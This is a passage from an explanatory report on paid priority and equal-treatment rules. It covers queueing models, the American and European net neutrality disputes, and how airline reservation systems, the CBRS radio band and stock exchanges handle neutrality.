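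A seller can gain only so much by slowing its service, because some customers leave. Lui (1985) studied officials who take bribes from people in a queue and concluded that it isn't obvious whether such an official earns more by working slowly, because some people won't join a queue that is too long and those who do may not offer more. Choi and Kim find a similar trade-off for their internet provider, which also charges households for access. Slowing the basic lane raises the price of the fast one but lowers what households will pay. The provider may therefore gain from slowing service in a tiered network, but not in a neutral one, where slower service only reduces the access fee.

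A regulator could in principle catch an operator that adds a delay on purpose. It would have a much harder time objecting to one that fails to expand capacity as demand grows, even though the effect on non-payers can be the same.

### Why the models disagree about investment

Internet providers have long argued that they need revenue from fast lanes to pay for better networks. Economists who modelled this reached different conclusions, mainly because they made different assumptions about how the price of priority changes as capacity grows.

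In the queue above, 10 percent more capacity shrinks the gap between payers and others from 4 minutes to 2.15, which reduces the most that a hurried user will pay by 46 percent. Choi and Kim call this the rent extraction effect, and it discourages a provider that sells priority from expanding. The provider in their model also collects access fees from households, and these rise with speed whether or not there are tiers. Because the fees could rise faster either with tiers or without them, Choi and Kim conclude that the overall effect on investment is ambiguous. The rent extraction effect depends on the assumption that total traffic stays the same, so extra capacity can only relieve congestion.

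Kim and Noh (2024), in *Reexamining Net Neutrality in a Queuing Model*, found a mistake in Choi and Kim's waiting times. Choi and Kim described a non-preemptive queue but used a formula for one in which payers interrupt other users. With the corrected formula, the average wait still doesn't change and the gap still narrows as capacity grows.

Who may buy priority also matters. In Choi and Kim's model, the provider sells priority to only one company, which is closer to a private contract than to a published tier. They compare this with a model by Cheng, Bandyopadhyay and Guo, in which both companies may buy priority and can end up paying without either gaining an advantage over the other. In that model, the provider always has more reason to expand under net neutrality.

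The result changes if faster service attracts new traffic. In 2012 Krämer and Wiewiorra modelled a provider that offers priority to all content companies on the same terms. In their model, a fast lane allows new delay-sensitive services that could not have worked on a congested network. Their added demand for priority gives the provider more reason to invest than under neutrality. This seems plausible for something like remote surgery, but less so for a city junction, where a paid fast lane is unlikely to create many new kinds of journey.

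Economides, in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, explained that people also use a service more once it has priority, which congests the fast lane again and reduces the benefit. Economides and Hermalin (2010) concluded in *The Economics of Network Neutrality* that neutrality makes better use of a given network than dividing its bandwidth into lanes. But they also found that, under general conditions, providers have the strongest incentive to add bandwidth when they can charge different prices to different customers. A likely reason is that these providers collect more of the value that new bandwidth creates. Economides and Hermalin could not say in general whether the extra investment makes up for the worse use of the existing network.

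Choi, Jeon and Kim (2017), in *Net Neutrality, Network Capacity, and Innovation at the Edges*, found that a content company that can buy priority spends less on improving its own delivery when network capacity is plentiful. When capacity is scarce, priority and the company's own spending reinforce each other, and priority can help delay-sensitive services get started.

Choi and Kim also consider self-preferencing. In their model, a provider that owns one of the content companies still gives priority to whichever company earns more per request, which is the one that would have bought it anyway. They infer that the worry about favouritism is unfounded, at least in the short run. That conclusion is too strong for a model with only two companies, in which the better earner always gets priority. The model also gives a reason for concern. If an independent provider could have charged only a low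 price for priority, a merged firm invests less than the independent one would, because congestion gives its own content an advantage.

None of these models is enough on its own to predict what providers will do, and the measured effects of broadband rules are a separate matter. The models are still a reason to ask whether faster service from a particular mediator would bring in new uses or only shorten the wait for existing ones.

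### Guaranteeing a minimum for the basic tier

One remedy is a quality floor, a minimum level of service for the basic tier. *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) explains that with two classes, the possible pairs of average waits lie on a straight line. Each end of the line is strict priority for one class. A floor moves the operator along this line. For example, if a quarter of users pay, and strict priority gives them an average wait of 1 minute and non-payers 5 minutes, capping the basic wait at 4.5 minutes raises the payers' wait to 2.5. Payers wait 1.5 minutes longer and non-payers only half a minute less, because there are three non-payers for every payer. The operator could comply by putting payers first only half of the time.

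If waits are capped at four minutes, so that nobody is worse off than before, payers also wait four minutes and get no advantage for their money. At fixed capacity, a minimum service guarantee can limit the harm to non-payers but can't remove it without removing the paid tier.

A floor is more useful against an operator that worsens the basic tier on purpose, if the regulator sets it in minutes or another unit that users notice. A rule that non-payers may wait no more than five times as long as payers would do nothing here, because strict priority produces that ratio anyway. The level of the floor also matters a good deal. Economides and Hermalin found that the benefit of a free slow lane depends on how much bandwidth the regulator reserves for it.

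Demand also changes. If arrivals rise from 0.8 to 0.9 a minute, the average wait is nine minutes even without tiers. The operator can then meet a cap of 4.5 minutes and still sell priority only if it adds capacity or turns some users away. A regulator would want to stop it from turning users away.

### Spending the revenue on more capacity

The other remedy is to require the operator to spend its priority revenue on capacity. When a quarter of users pay, a 10 percent expansion cuts the non-payers' wait to 2.96 minutes, below the original four. An expansion of about 4 percent would leave them no worse off. The expansion needed rises to 9 percent when half of users pay and to nearly 16 percent when three quarters pay. With three quarters paying, a 10 percent expansion still leaves non-payers waiting 5.33 minutes.

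Whether non-payers have gained from the priority tier depends on what would have happened without it. If the operator or the city would have built the same capacity anyway, everyone would now be waiting 2.42 minutes, and the tier makes each non-payer wait about half a minute longer. Earmarking priority revenue for the network also doesn't guarantee extra capacity, because an operator that puts in $1 million of that revenue can take out $1 million it was already going to spend there. A sensible rule would therefore set a capacity target and depend less on which account the money came from.

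Revenue from priority also falls as capacity expands. An operator charging $3 for priority would lose all its buyers after the 10 percent expansion unless it cut the price to about $2.15. It therefore has a reason to delay expansion, as does a city that has come to rely on the income. *Decentralized Regulation of a Queue* reaches a related result about bidding for priority. When all customers' service times follow the same distribution, bidding leads the right number of customers to join and serves them in the best order, but the most profitable service speed is never faster than the speed that is best for society and may be slower.

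Combining the two remedies deals with part of this problem. If the regulator fixes the basic wait at its level before tiers, four minutes in this example, the operator has to add capacity before it can sell priority, and has to add more for each additional group of buyers.

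## What did the net neutrality dispute show about paid fast lanes?

American regulators banned internet providers from selling priority to websites in 2015 and again in 2024, but neither ban is in force. The European Union has applied a similar rule since 2016 and is now rewriting it. After two decades of argument, there is still little direct evidence about what paid fast lanes do, because hardly any website or app seems to have bought one, even where it was legal. The dispute shows more about how to write an equal-treatment rule for a network, and how easily a definition or an exception can undo one.

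### Wu's proposal

In *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003), the legal scholar Tim Wu examined the contracts of large American cable and telephone companies. Some forbade customers to log in to an office network from home, share a connection over a home network or run a server. Because a few heavy users can slow down a whole neighbourhood, Wu proposed letting providers protect their networks from harm, but not by singling out particular applications. If online games used too much capacity, the provider should charge for capacity, so that keen players could buy more without needing permission to play.

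This rule is close to the carrier's duty applied to data. A game and a film that put the same load on the line are similarly situated, so the provider has no accepted reason to treat them differently. Wu preferred this rule to forcing cable companies to open their lines to rival internet providers, as many reformers then wanted.

Wu mostly worried about providers restricting what their own customers could do. The idea of charging websites became prominent in 2005, when Ed Whitacre, who ran the telephone company SBC, complained that firms like Google wanted to "use my pipes free". Critics usually replied that SBC's customers had already paid for the network and had requested the traffic.

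### What the American rules banned

The Federal Communications Commission's early attempts to enforce neutrality failed in court. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down most of the Commission's 2010 rules because they imposed a carrier's duties on companies that the Commission had not classified as carriers. So in 2015 the Commission reclassified broadband as a "telecommunications service", the category that the Communications Act treats as common carriage. It also banned providers from blocking lawful content, throttling traffic (slowing it down because of its content or the application it came from), and engaging in paid prioritisation.

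The Commission defined paid prioritisation as favouring some traffic over other traffic, either in return for something of value from a third party or to benefit an affiliated company (self-preferencing). The ban was stricter than railway law had been, because it covered fast lanes that any website could buy at a published price as well as secret contracts. Households could still pay more for a faster line, since that speeds up everything they do online.

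Providers could still slow or block traffic if the purpose was mainly technical, such as stopping an attack or easing congestion, and the measure was tailored to that purpose. This exception did not cover paid prioritisation, for which a provider had to request a waiver and show a significant public benefit. The three bans did not apply to services that ran over the same wires without giving general access to the internet, such as a cable company's own telephone service. The Commission also chose not to set broadband prices or require filed tariffs, much as it had done with long-distance telephone companies.

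The 2024 order restored the three bans and addressed the newer possibility that a provider might speed up chosen applications without deliberately slowing the rest. On a busy link, speeding up some traffic slows the rest, as Kleinrock's conservation law implies. The Commission therefore stated that speeding up traffic because of its content or application could count as throttling everything else.

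### Why both bans fell

In December 2017 a new majority at the Commission moved broadband back to the more lightly regulated category of "information service". It argued that carrier regulation had discouraged investment and that competition, antitrust law and consumer protection law were enough to deal with abuses. Once the repeal took effect in June 2018, providers could sell fast lanes as long as they disclosed the practice.

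The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 order in 2016 and most of the repeal in 2019, although the two rested on opposite readings of the same statute. It could uphold both because, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, two months after the Commission voted to bring the bans back. A panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio, then put the new order on hold before it took effect.

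On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck the order down. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the judges interpreted the statute themselves and concluded that broadband providers offer only an information service. The Communications Act defines a telecommunications service, roughly, as carrying a user's chosen information between points the user chooses, without changing it. An information service offers the ability to acquire, store or process information by means of telecommunications. The judges accepted that providers use telecommunications, but asked "whether they do so while offering to consumers the capability to do more". They found that providers do, because broadband customers can retrieve and store information. They also held that mobile broadband is a "private" mobile service, which the Commission cannot regulate as a common carrier either.

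Supporters of the order object that most of what broadband offers beyond carrying data comes from other companies. Google stores a Gmail user's email, for example, and the broadband provider only carries the messages. That seems a fair description of broadband use today, but less so of the 1990s, when Congress wrote the definitions and many providers sold email and web pages along with the connection. The ruling depended on what kind of business broadband is, not on whether paid fast lanes do any harm.

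The Commission's outgoing chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, asked Congress to put net neutrality into federal law. Congress has not done so, and the main groups that had defended the order decided in 2025 not to take the case to the Supreme Court. An equal-treatment duty for American networks therefore needs a new federal statute or action by the states.

### The state laws that remain

When the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 2019, it threw out the part that barred states from making their own rules. California had passed a law with the same three bans in 2018. The law also restricts zero-rating, in which a provider does not count some services' data against a customer's monthly allowance. Providers may not take money for zero-rating or apply it to only some of the applications in a category. They also may not get around the bans by charging fees where networks connect.

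Industry groups sued, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. It reasoned that the Commission could not stop a state from regulating broadband because the Commission had given up its own authority to regulate broadband providers as carriers. By that reasoning, the Sixth Circuit's ruling makes the state laws safer, because it leaves the Commission with even less authority.

Washington State also binds providers directly. Oregon, Vermont and Maine rely mainly on refusing state contracts to providers that don't follow neutrality rules, and Colorado can take back broadband subsidies. These measures are weaker because a provider can give up the contract or subsidy. California's law has had effects well outside the state. In 2021 AT&T ended a programme across the country that let companies pay to have their data left out of customers' allowances. It blamed the Californian law, saying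 that the internet does not stop at state borders.

### Article 3 of the European regulation

The European Union set its net neutrality rule in Regulation 2015/2120, which has applied since April 2016. Article 3 gives users the right to access and distribute content and to use any application or device. Providers and customers may agree on prices, speeds and data volumes, but these agreements may not limit those rights.

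The article then requires providers to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends or receives it. Providers may still manage traffic "reasonably", and may distinguish between categories of traffic with objectively different technical needs. For instance, a half-second delay disrupts a video call more than an email. These measures must be transparent and proportionate, may not rest on commercial considerations and may not last longer than necessary. Providers may take harsher measures, such as blocking or slowing a particular service, only to obey another law, protect the network's security or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion.

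The Court of Justice has read the equal-treatment duty strictly. Deutsche Telekom had offered customers music and video that did not use up their data, a practice called zero-rating, and let any streaming company join the scheme free of charge. In 2021 the Court held that such offers break the duty, even when they are open to every streaming company, because they distinguish between kinds of traffic for commercial reasons.

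The exception is for specialised services, which have guaranteed quality and may run beside ordinary internet access. A provider may offer one if it is optimised for specific content or applications that need the optimisation to reach a particular level of quality. The network must have enough capacity to carry the service in addition to internet access. The service may not be a substitute for internet access or reduce its availability or general quality for other users.

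The last two conditions resemble the quality floor for a queue's basic tier. Suppose a mobile mast can carry 1,000 megabits per second and 100 people share it in the busiest hour, so each gets 10. If the operator reserves 200 for a specialised service, each person gets 8. To keep them at 10, the operator has to add 200 megabits per second of capacity first or sell the service only where there is spare capacity. The rule is looser in practice, because one of the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) allows an effect on mobile users that is unavoidable, minimal and brief.

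### When a network slice is a fast lane

Fifth-generation mobile networks make such reservations much easier. An operator can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, called slices, each with its own capacity and limits on delay. How the law treats a slice depends on what the operator uses it for.

A broadcaster that films a football match with wireless cameras needs a steady upload speed in a stadium where 50,000 people are sending videos. Ordinary internet access can't guarantee this, so a network slice for the cameras is probably a specialised service if the masts have capacity for it. A slice that a film streaming company buys so that its films never pause should count as a paid fast lane, because the films already work on an ordinary connection and the optimisation isn't necessary. A slice that a customer buys to speed up everything on their phone is an ordinary service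 tier. BEREC, the body in which Europe's national telecoms regulators work together, accepts different quality levels in its guidelines, provided that they don't depend on the application.

The difficult cases are services such as video calls and online games, which work well on a good connection and badly on a crowded one. Whether they need a slice depends on the connection used as the benchmark. They don't need one on a typical home connection in the evening, but almost any live service does at a railway station at rush hour, and using that benchmark could make the exception so broad that the rule has little effect. The regulation does not specify the benchmark, so much depends on who interprets it.

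### The Digital Networks Act

On 21 January 2026 the European Commission proposed moving the neutrality rules into a much larger telecoms law, the Digital Networks Act. The European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act*, an official summary of the proposal, says it keeps the principles of net neutrality in full and adds a way to clarify them for innovative services. Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026) also finds only limited changes. The main one is that the Commission could adopt binding detailed rules, called implementing acts, on how providers may offer specialised services. It would have to consult BEREC first, but its rules would rank above BEREC's guidelines.

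The digital rights group epicenter.works objects to this in *Digital Networks Act* (2026), arguing that the Commission acts politically and lacks the regulators' expertise, and that BEREC was already consulting on guidance for slicing. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants more certainty for operators, but it also dislikes the clause. Its *Delivering EU scale in connectivity* (2026) asks for the rules on specialised services to be set in the law itself, because waiting for implementing acts would prolong the uncertainty. The two groups would surely write different rules, but both have reason to fear a benchmark that a later Commission can change.

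The proposal also drops 18 of the old regulation's first 19 recitals. According to epicenter.works, the Court of Justice relied heavily on these in its zero-rating decisions, and courts might decide similar cases differently without them. This is a reasonable worry, though operators could lose too, because the dropped recitals include the one that tolerates brief effects on mobile users. The group also believes that a change of wording would make regulators judge network capacity area by area, which could hurt rural users. This is less convincing, because a local test would be more likely than a network-wide average to reveal an overloaded mast in a village.

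A second part of the proposal concerns interconnection, the points where separate networks hand traffic to each other. A provider can slow a website by letting these points fill up, without changing the order of packets inside its own network. In early 2014, after its streams to customers of the American cable company Comcast had become slow, Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for direct connections. By Netflix's own measurements, its average speed on Comcast rose by about two thirds between January and March. Customers would have had trouble distinguishing this from paid priority, although Comcast had not sold Netflix the right to have its packets sent ahead of others.

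European telephone companies have long wanted large websites to pay for the traffic they send, and call this "fair share". The Commission proposed only a voluntary conciliation procedure, in which national regulators, with BEREC's advice, would help the two sides reach agreement. Tech Policy Press' *EU’s Digital Networks Act Leaves Big Tech Untouched, Sparks Net Neutrality Concerns* reports that Connect Europe, the operators' association, wanted binding arbitration instead, while CCIA Europe, which represents cloud and content companies, called conciliation a "step backwards".

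epicenter.works argues that fees would be a break with how the internet works. Citing industry surveys, it puts the share of paid agreements between networks at 0.27 percent in 2011 and 0.0004 percent in 2021. Those figures count agreements and not traffic, however, so a few paid contracts with the largest providers could still cover a good part of what households watch. The group itself says that a handful of the largest telecoms companies already demand such payments, and it has filed a complaint against Deutsche Telekom over the practice.

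### Where Parliament and the governments stand

Drafts in the European Parliament go further than the Commission did. The draft opinion of its consumer protection committee, which leaked in June, would make conciliation mandatory and require the Commission to adopt the implementing acts that the original text only permits. It would also let providers treat categories of traffic differently as long as they treat all traffic within a category alike, and it would drop the old requirement that such measures be temporary and free of commercial motives.

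epicenter.works' *Analysis of the IMCO Draft Opinion* (2026) points out that a provider often can't tell the categories apart. Much traffic is encrypted, and a live video can travel as ordinary web requests. Users also differ in what they find urgent, as an architect may care most about an upload to a client while a gamer cares about the game. The draft would exempt machine-to-machine connections and non-public networks altogether, and epicenter.works warns that makers of e-readers or virtual reality headsets could use this to give their own devices a fast lane. That would be self-preferencing through a side door, and smaller rivals without millions of devices could not copy it.

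The industry committee leads the negotiations for Parliament. Its rapporteur, the Polish member Michał Kobosko, has proposed mandatory dispute resolution and a new class of "significant traffic providers". According to Loi's *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (2026), the class would include any company that originates or delivers at least 2 percent of the traffic reaching users in the Union, averaged over peak hours in the previous year. Loi, who calls the threshold arbitrary, writes for a website run by the technology industry's lobby, but how anyone would measure 2 percent across thousands of networks is still a good question. *Digital Networks Act Opens Clear Path to Network Fees, Study Warns* (CCIA, 2026), from the same lobby, promotes a study that found two legal routes to network fees even in the Commission's milder text.

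National governments have been more cautious. In a progress report from 2 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council of the EU records that governments welcomed the core neutrality principles but raised questions about the use of implementing acts. Some doubted that even voluntary conciliation would add anything. A week later, *Digital Networks Act* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that several ministers had criticised the plan as too centralised and asked for more time.

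By the end of October, committee members were still at the stage of proposing amendments to Kobosko's report, so the law was some way from adoption. The neutrality rules were still unsettled on 1 December. In an open letter published that day, *Hören Sie auf, an der Netzneutralität zu rütteln, Herr Wildberger!* (Lensing, 2026), the German association D64 asked the minister Karsten Wildberger to defend and strengthen the rules in Brussels and to stop "shaking" them.

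### Throttling, and the fast lanes that did not appear

The best measurements of discrimination come from Wehe, a phone app by researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere. The app plays back recorded traffic from a service such as YouTube, then sends the same data again, disguised so the network can't recognise it. If the recognisable version is consistently slower, the provider is singling it out. In a study published in 2019, Fangfan Li, David Choffnes and colleagues analysed about a million tests by 126,249 users on 2,735 providers' networks. They found such treatment at 30 providers in seven countries. Most of the large American mobile companies were slowing video at all hours, so congestion is unlikely to be the reason.

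Some of this throttling began before the repeal. T-Mobile started limiting video to roughly DVD quality in November 2015, while the federal bans were in force. It let customers switch the limit off and did not count many video services against their data allowance. AT&T's network slowed Netflix and YouTube but not Amazon's video service, perhaps because its software failed to recognise Amazon's traffic. An advantage like that can arise without anyone paying for it, and the companies whose video was slowed would have had trouble noticing it.

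No large American provider is known to have sold websites priority over the ordinary internet since 2018. In *Net Fatality*, a report paid for by the British operator Virgin Media O2, Howard (2026) takes this as proof that the bans were unnecessary. Howard writes that, apart from a dispute over video traffic in 2018, "the prophets of doom have not been vindicated". epicenter.works draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of such deals. The group asks why, if neutrality rules hold back valuable new services, these services have not appeared at any scale in the many countries without such rules.

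Both arguments have some merit, but each weakens the other side's case more than it strengthens its own. Some providers could have sold fast lanes but did not. Their record gives little support to either the abuses that campaigners predicted or the large revenues that operators say they are missing.

The American experience is also a weak test. California, the most populous state, has its own net neutrality law, and a provider that built a fast-lane business after 2018 had to expect a new federal ban, which came in 2024. The biggest websites also had less need to pay for priority, because they place their own servers inside or next to providers' networks. This shortens the distance their data travels without giving it priority over other traffic.

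Providers have been more interested in selling priority to their own customers. In May 2024 AT&T introduced Turbo, which costs $7 a month and gives a phone priority on a busy network, whatever the customer is doing. It is an ordinary service tier, and as usual with such tiers, customers who don't buy it get worse service when the network is busy. In 2025 Verizon began using a network slice to improve video calls for subscribers to its most expensive plan. The customer pays, but Verizon chooses which type of application benefits. In Europe it would have to show that video calls need the slice.

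### Whether the rules reduced investment

American estimates differ on whether investment rose or fell after the 2015 order. The economist Hal Singer compared 2016 with 2014 and found that capital spending at twelve large providers had fallen by 5.6 percent. Derek Turner of the campaign group Free Press compared the two years after the order with the two years before it and found a rise of about 5 percent among publicly traded providers. They chose different companies and periods and disagreed about which spending to count. Neither comparison shows what the companies would have spent without the order.

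George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, estimated in 2017 that the threat of carrier regulation had cut telecoms investment by at least a fifth between 2011 and 2015, or some $30 billion to $40 billion a year. He used other industries as a comparison group, assuming that telecoms investment would otherwise have moved in step with investment in industries such as machinery and plastics. That is hard to believe, because telecoms companies rebuild their networks in waves. Christopher Hooton, then chief economist of a trade group for internet companies, used several data sets and methods and found that the American rule changes had no measurable effect on investment.

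The strongest evidence against the rules comes from a study of 32 OECD countries from 2003 to 2019, in which Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues estimated that neutrality regulation reduced investment in fibre by 22 to 25 percent. A panel of this size is much better than a before-and-after comparison in one country. But many of the countries are European Union members that came under the rules at the same time in 2016, so it is difficult to separate the rules' effect from whatever else was happening to European telecoms. The study also measures the rules as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of banning paid fast lanes. Lost fast-lane revenue seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, because so few fast lanes are on sale anywhere.

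### The case for repeal in Britain

Britain kept the EU's net neutrality rules when it left. Howard's report, published in June 2026 for a government review of the mobile market, is the most detailed recent argument for dropping them. British mobile revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell from £21 billion in 2014 to £14.1 billion in 2024, while the government wants advanced networks that could cost up to £34 billion by 2030. Howard estimates that repeal could raise £174 million to £871 million a year in new revenue, plus a one-off efficiency gain of £384 million. Together these would be worth £142 million to £557 million a year in extra or better-used investment, equal to 8 to 31 percent of current investment.

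The top of the revenue range is five times the bottom, which shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. Even the highest investment figure, sustained for five years, would total about £2.8 billion, a small part of the £34 billion.

Howard's examples are more persuasive than the totals. A few seconds' delay matters more to a driver who needs a map before the next junction, or to someone trying to pay for parking from a concrete basement, than to someone watching a video. Howard describes net neutrality as requiring networks to treat all packets identically. That overstates the law, which lets providers manage categories of traffic with different technical needs and, as the report concedes, allows specialised services and differentiated retail offers. Howard's underlying complaint is that these routes are too slow and cumbersome for an operator that just wants maps to load. That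 may well be true, but it is a reason to simplify the exceptions, which can be done without letting a map company pay to load faster than its rivals.

Howard also warns that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online for their users, will not reach their full potential under the present rules. Neither the network operator nor the customer knows which of an agent's messages are urgent, because no human is sending them, but the agent can presumably identify them. If customers are allowed to mark some of their own traffic as urgent, their agents could do it for them, and the operator would not have to favour some AI companies over others.

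Regulators have not been asking for repeal. *Netzneutralität* (2026), the tenth annual neutrality report from the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR, calls the open internet an economic advantage and a guarantee of digital participation, and RTR wants to preserve it. The report came out in the same month as Howard's and was not a response to it, but it describes the same shift in the subject. RTR first worked on transparency and zero-rating, and now deals increasingly with differences in quality and virtual networks.

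Howard and epicenter.works agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Howard sees no objection in principle to customers choosing which services get priority, and epicenter.works also prefers to leave that choice to the paying customer. Under such a rule, customers who don't pay for priority would still wait longer at a crowded mast, but no website could pay to get ahead of a competitor.

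## Which automated gatekeepers already work under equal-treatment rules?

Regulators have written equal-treatment rules for airline reservation systems, a shared US radio band, stock exchanges and drone traffic services. The rules worked best where the operator was not itself competing for access and where outsiders could measure violations. Banning the sale of priority seems to have mattered less, since the US government openly auctions priority in the radio band.

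### How airlines ranked their own flights first

In 1976 American Airlines and United Airlines began installing terminals for their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. An agent typed in two cities and a departure time, and the system listed suitable flights, including those of other airlines, one screen at a time. Agents booked most tickets from the first screen.

The owners programmed the ranking in their own favour. Suppose a travel agent requests a 9:00 flight. A rival has one at 9:10, and the system's owner has one at 9:45. If the software ranks flights by how far they are from the requested time, the rival's comes first. If it also adds a 60-minute penalty to every rival flight, the rival's score rises from 10 minutes to 70, and the owner's flight, at 45, comes first. American and United also sold better positions to other airlines, called co-hosts, so the displays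 combined self-preferencing with paid steering. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that preferential display was the system's "competitive raison d'être".

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, issued rules for computer reservation systems in 1984, before Congress abolished it at the end of that year. Each system had to offer a main display that did not use an airline's identity, directly or indirectly, to order flights. It had to apply the same criteria to every airline, disclose them on request and charge airlines non-discriminatory fees. United challenged the rules in court and lost. The display rule was fairly easy to police because an airline could check an agent's terminal to see where its flights appeared.

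### The bias that survived

Subtler penalties replaced the crude ones. Some displays listed every on-line connection, where the passenger stays with one airline, ahead of every interline connection, where the passenger changes to another. A seven-hour journey on one large airline could then appear above a five-hour journey on two small ones. The same criterion applied to every airline, but it favoured those with big networks, including the systems' owners. Thirteen years after the original rules, the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) required each system to offer at least one display without this preference.

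Code-sharing, in which several airlines sell seats on the same aircraft under their own flight numbers, caused another problem. Even when the ranking is neutral, a journey listed under three codes fills half of a six-line screen and pushes competitors onto the next screen.

Airlines also paid agencies extra commission for sending them more passengers, which gave agents a reason to favor those airlines even when the system listed flights neutrally. Studies in the late 1980s found that agencies using an airline's system booked more seats on that airline than its flights alone would explain. Commissions probably account for part of this. Agencies also often chose the system of the airline that was strongest in their city, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the software.

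The equal-fee rule did little to restrain the owners, since American owned Sabre and paid its booking fees to itself. Contracts made it difficult for airlines to buy less of the service until the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (1997) banned clauses that stopped an airline from choosing its level of participation in a system.

### From a ban on bias to a duty to disclose it

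By 2002 American had spun off Sabre, and passengers were buying tickets on the internet. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations; Statements of General Policy* (2002) made proposals as part of an ongoing review of whether the rules were still necessary. In January 2004 the department decided they were not. Its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of them immediately and kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July 2004. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012), which still printed the lapsed rules, shows that they covered systems "for travel agents", so they would have missed much of the new market anyway.

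An independent system has no flights of its own to favour, which was the argument for repeal, but it can have other reasons to move an airline down the list. In January 2011, Sabre, which American had built, made American's fares harder to find in its displays during a dispute over the airline's plan to bypass the reservation systems and connect directly to agencies. A Texas judge temporarily ordered Sabre to stop, and the companies later settled.

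The current American rule is weaker. The Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) prohibits airlines and ticket agents from undisclosed bias in flight search results. The rule is now in the department's *14 CFR Part 256*, whose headings include minimum disclosures for biased displays and "No requirement to provide access to systems". A booking site may therefore sell the top position in its results if it discloses this, and it need not list every airline.

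The European Union kept the ban. It adopted a code of conduct for airline reservation systems in 1989 and replaced it with Regulation 80/2009. The main display must be neutral and comprehensive, and its ranking may not depend directly or indirectly on the airline's identity. An annex is much stricter about displays than the American rules were. A system that does not rank by fare must list non-stop flights by departure time and then all other options by total journey time, and no more than two airlines may list the same code-shared flight. The 2009 regulation gave systems and airlines more freedom to negotiate fees, so it protects equal treatment in the display more firmly than equal fees.

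The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover for breaking the code, but it has rarely done so. In 1999, under the older version, it fined Lufthansa €10,000 for an incentive that steered German agents towards Amadeus, a system Lufthansa partly owned. The code is still in force, although the Commission has been reviewing it for several years as it considers broader rules on digital ticketing. Its original purpose has become less relevant since the airlines that founded Amadeus sold their shares. Airlines also now sell many of their tickets on their own websites, where they don't have to rank flights neutrally.

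### Auctioned priority in a shared radio band

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. In the United States, the band from 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz belonged mainly to Navy radars and satellite ground stations, which left it idle across much of the country much of the time. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened it to other users on condition that software coordinates them. The FCC (2016) described this software, the Spectrum Access System, as an "advanced frequency coordinator". It assigns each base station a channel and a power limit.

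eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), a continuously updated online copy of the rules, sets out three levels of access. Existing users come first. When sensors detect a military signal, the system has 300 seconds to move other users to a free channel or suspend them. Holders of priority licences come next. Everyone else may use what remains without a licence fee, but must accept interference from the two groups above and from each other.

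The government sells the priority licences by auction. Each covers one 10-megahertz channel in one county for ten years. In 2020 bidders paid about $4.6 billion for 20,625 of them.

Several limits protect users who don't buy a priority licence. A county can have at most seven of these licences, and no holder may have more than four. The seven take up 70 of the band's 150 megahertz, so at least 80 remain for ordinary users whenever the military is not transmitting. This is a quality floor of the kind described earlier, measured in units anyone can check. A licence also gives protection only around operating stations, and a station that has not contacted the system for seven days no longer counts as operating. If a phone company buys a licence for a large county and builds only in the main town, a farm 40 kilometres away can use the same channel for free.

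The equal-treatment duty falls on administrators, the private companies that run the software. They must make all channel assignments "in a non-discriminatory manner" and charge reasonable fees, which the FCC reviews on request and can order changed. When a licence holder leases spectrum to another company, the system must treat that company's equipment the same as the holder's "similarly situated" equipment. This rule applies the old carrier test to software. Administrators must also keep records for five years.

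An administrator could still gain from favouritism. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *FCC Spectrum Access System (SAS) Administrators* describes one administrator, Federated Wireless, as serving companies in telecommunications, energy, hotels, retail and other industries. A large customer would pay well for whichever of two available channels had less interference. Such favours are difficult because all administrators must calculate protected areas in the same way and share the data needed to coordinate, and because their customers can move to a competitor. FCC staff also supervise the administrators, working closely with the Defense Department and the agency that manages federal spectrum.

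The equal-treatment duty and the auction are compatible because they bind different parties. The government defines priority and collects the auction money. The administrator applies the ranking and earns the same reasonable fee however well or badly ordinary users are served, and it cannot sell more priority by making the ordinary tier worse.

The FCC is not known to have found any administrator guilty of discrimination. The software applied the 2015 and 2018 licence rules with equal impartiality, and the fiercest arguments have been about the size and length of the licences. Under the 2015 rules, each licence covered a census tract, which is much smaller than a county, and lasted three years. In 2018, after lobbying by mobile phone companies, the FCC expanded the licences to whole counties and made them last longer. Factories and small rural providers objected that they could afford a licence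 for their own neighbourhood but not for a whole county.

### Equal cables, unequal fees

A stock exchange's matching engine is a program that pairs buyers with sellers. It generally fills the orders with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first, so a trader whose order arrives a millionth of a second after another's may find the shares gone.

Exchanges rent out space for traders' computers in the same building as the matching engine. Traders who rent it are paying for priority over those outside, but they all get the same service. A signal takes about five nanoseconds to travel a metre of optical fibre, so a trader 50 metres closer to the engine would have a lead of 250 nanoseconds, which is enough to matter to the fastest firms. To prevent this, the large American exchanges give every customer in the building the same length of cable and coil up the surplus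 for those who sit nearby.

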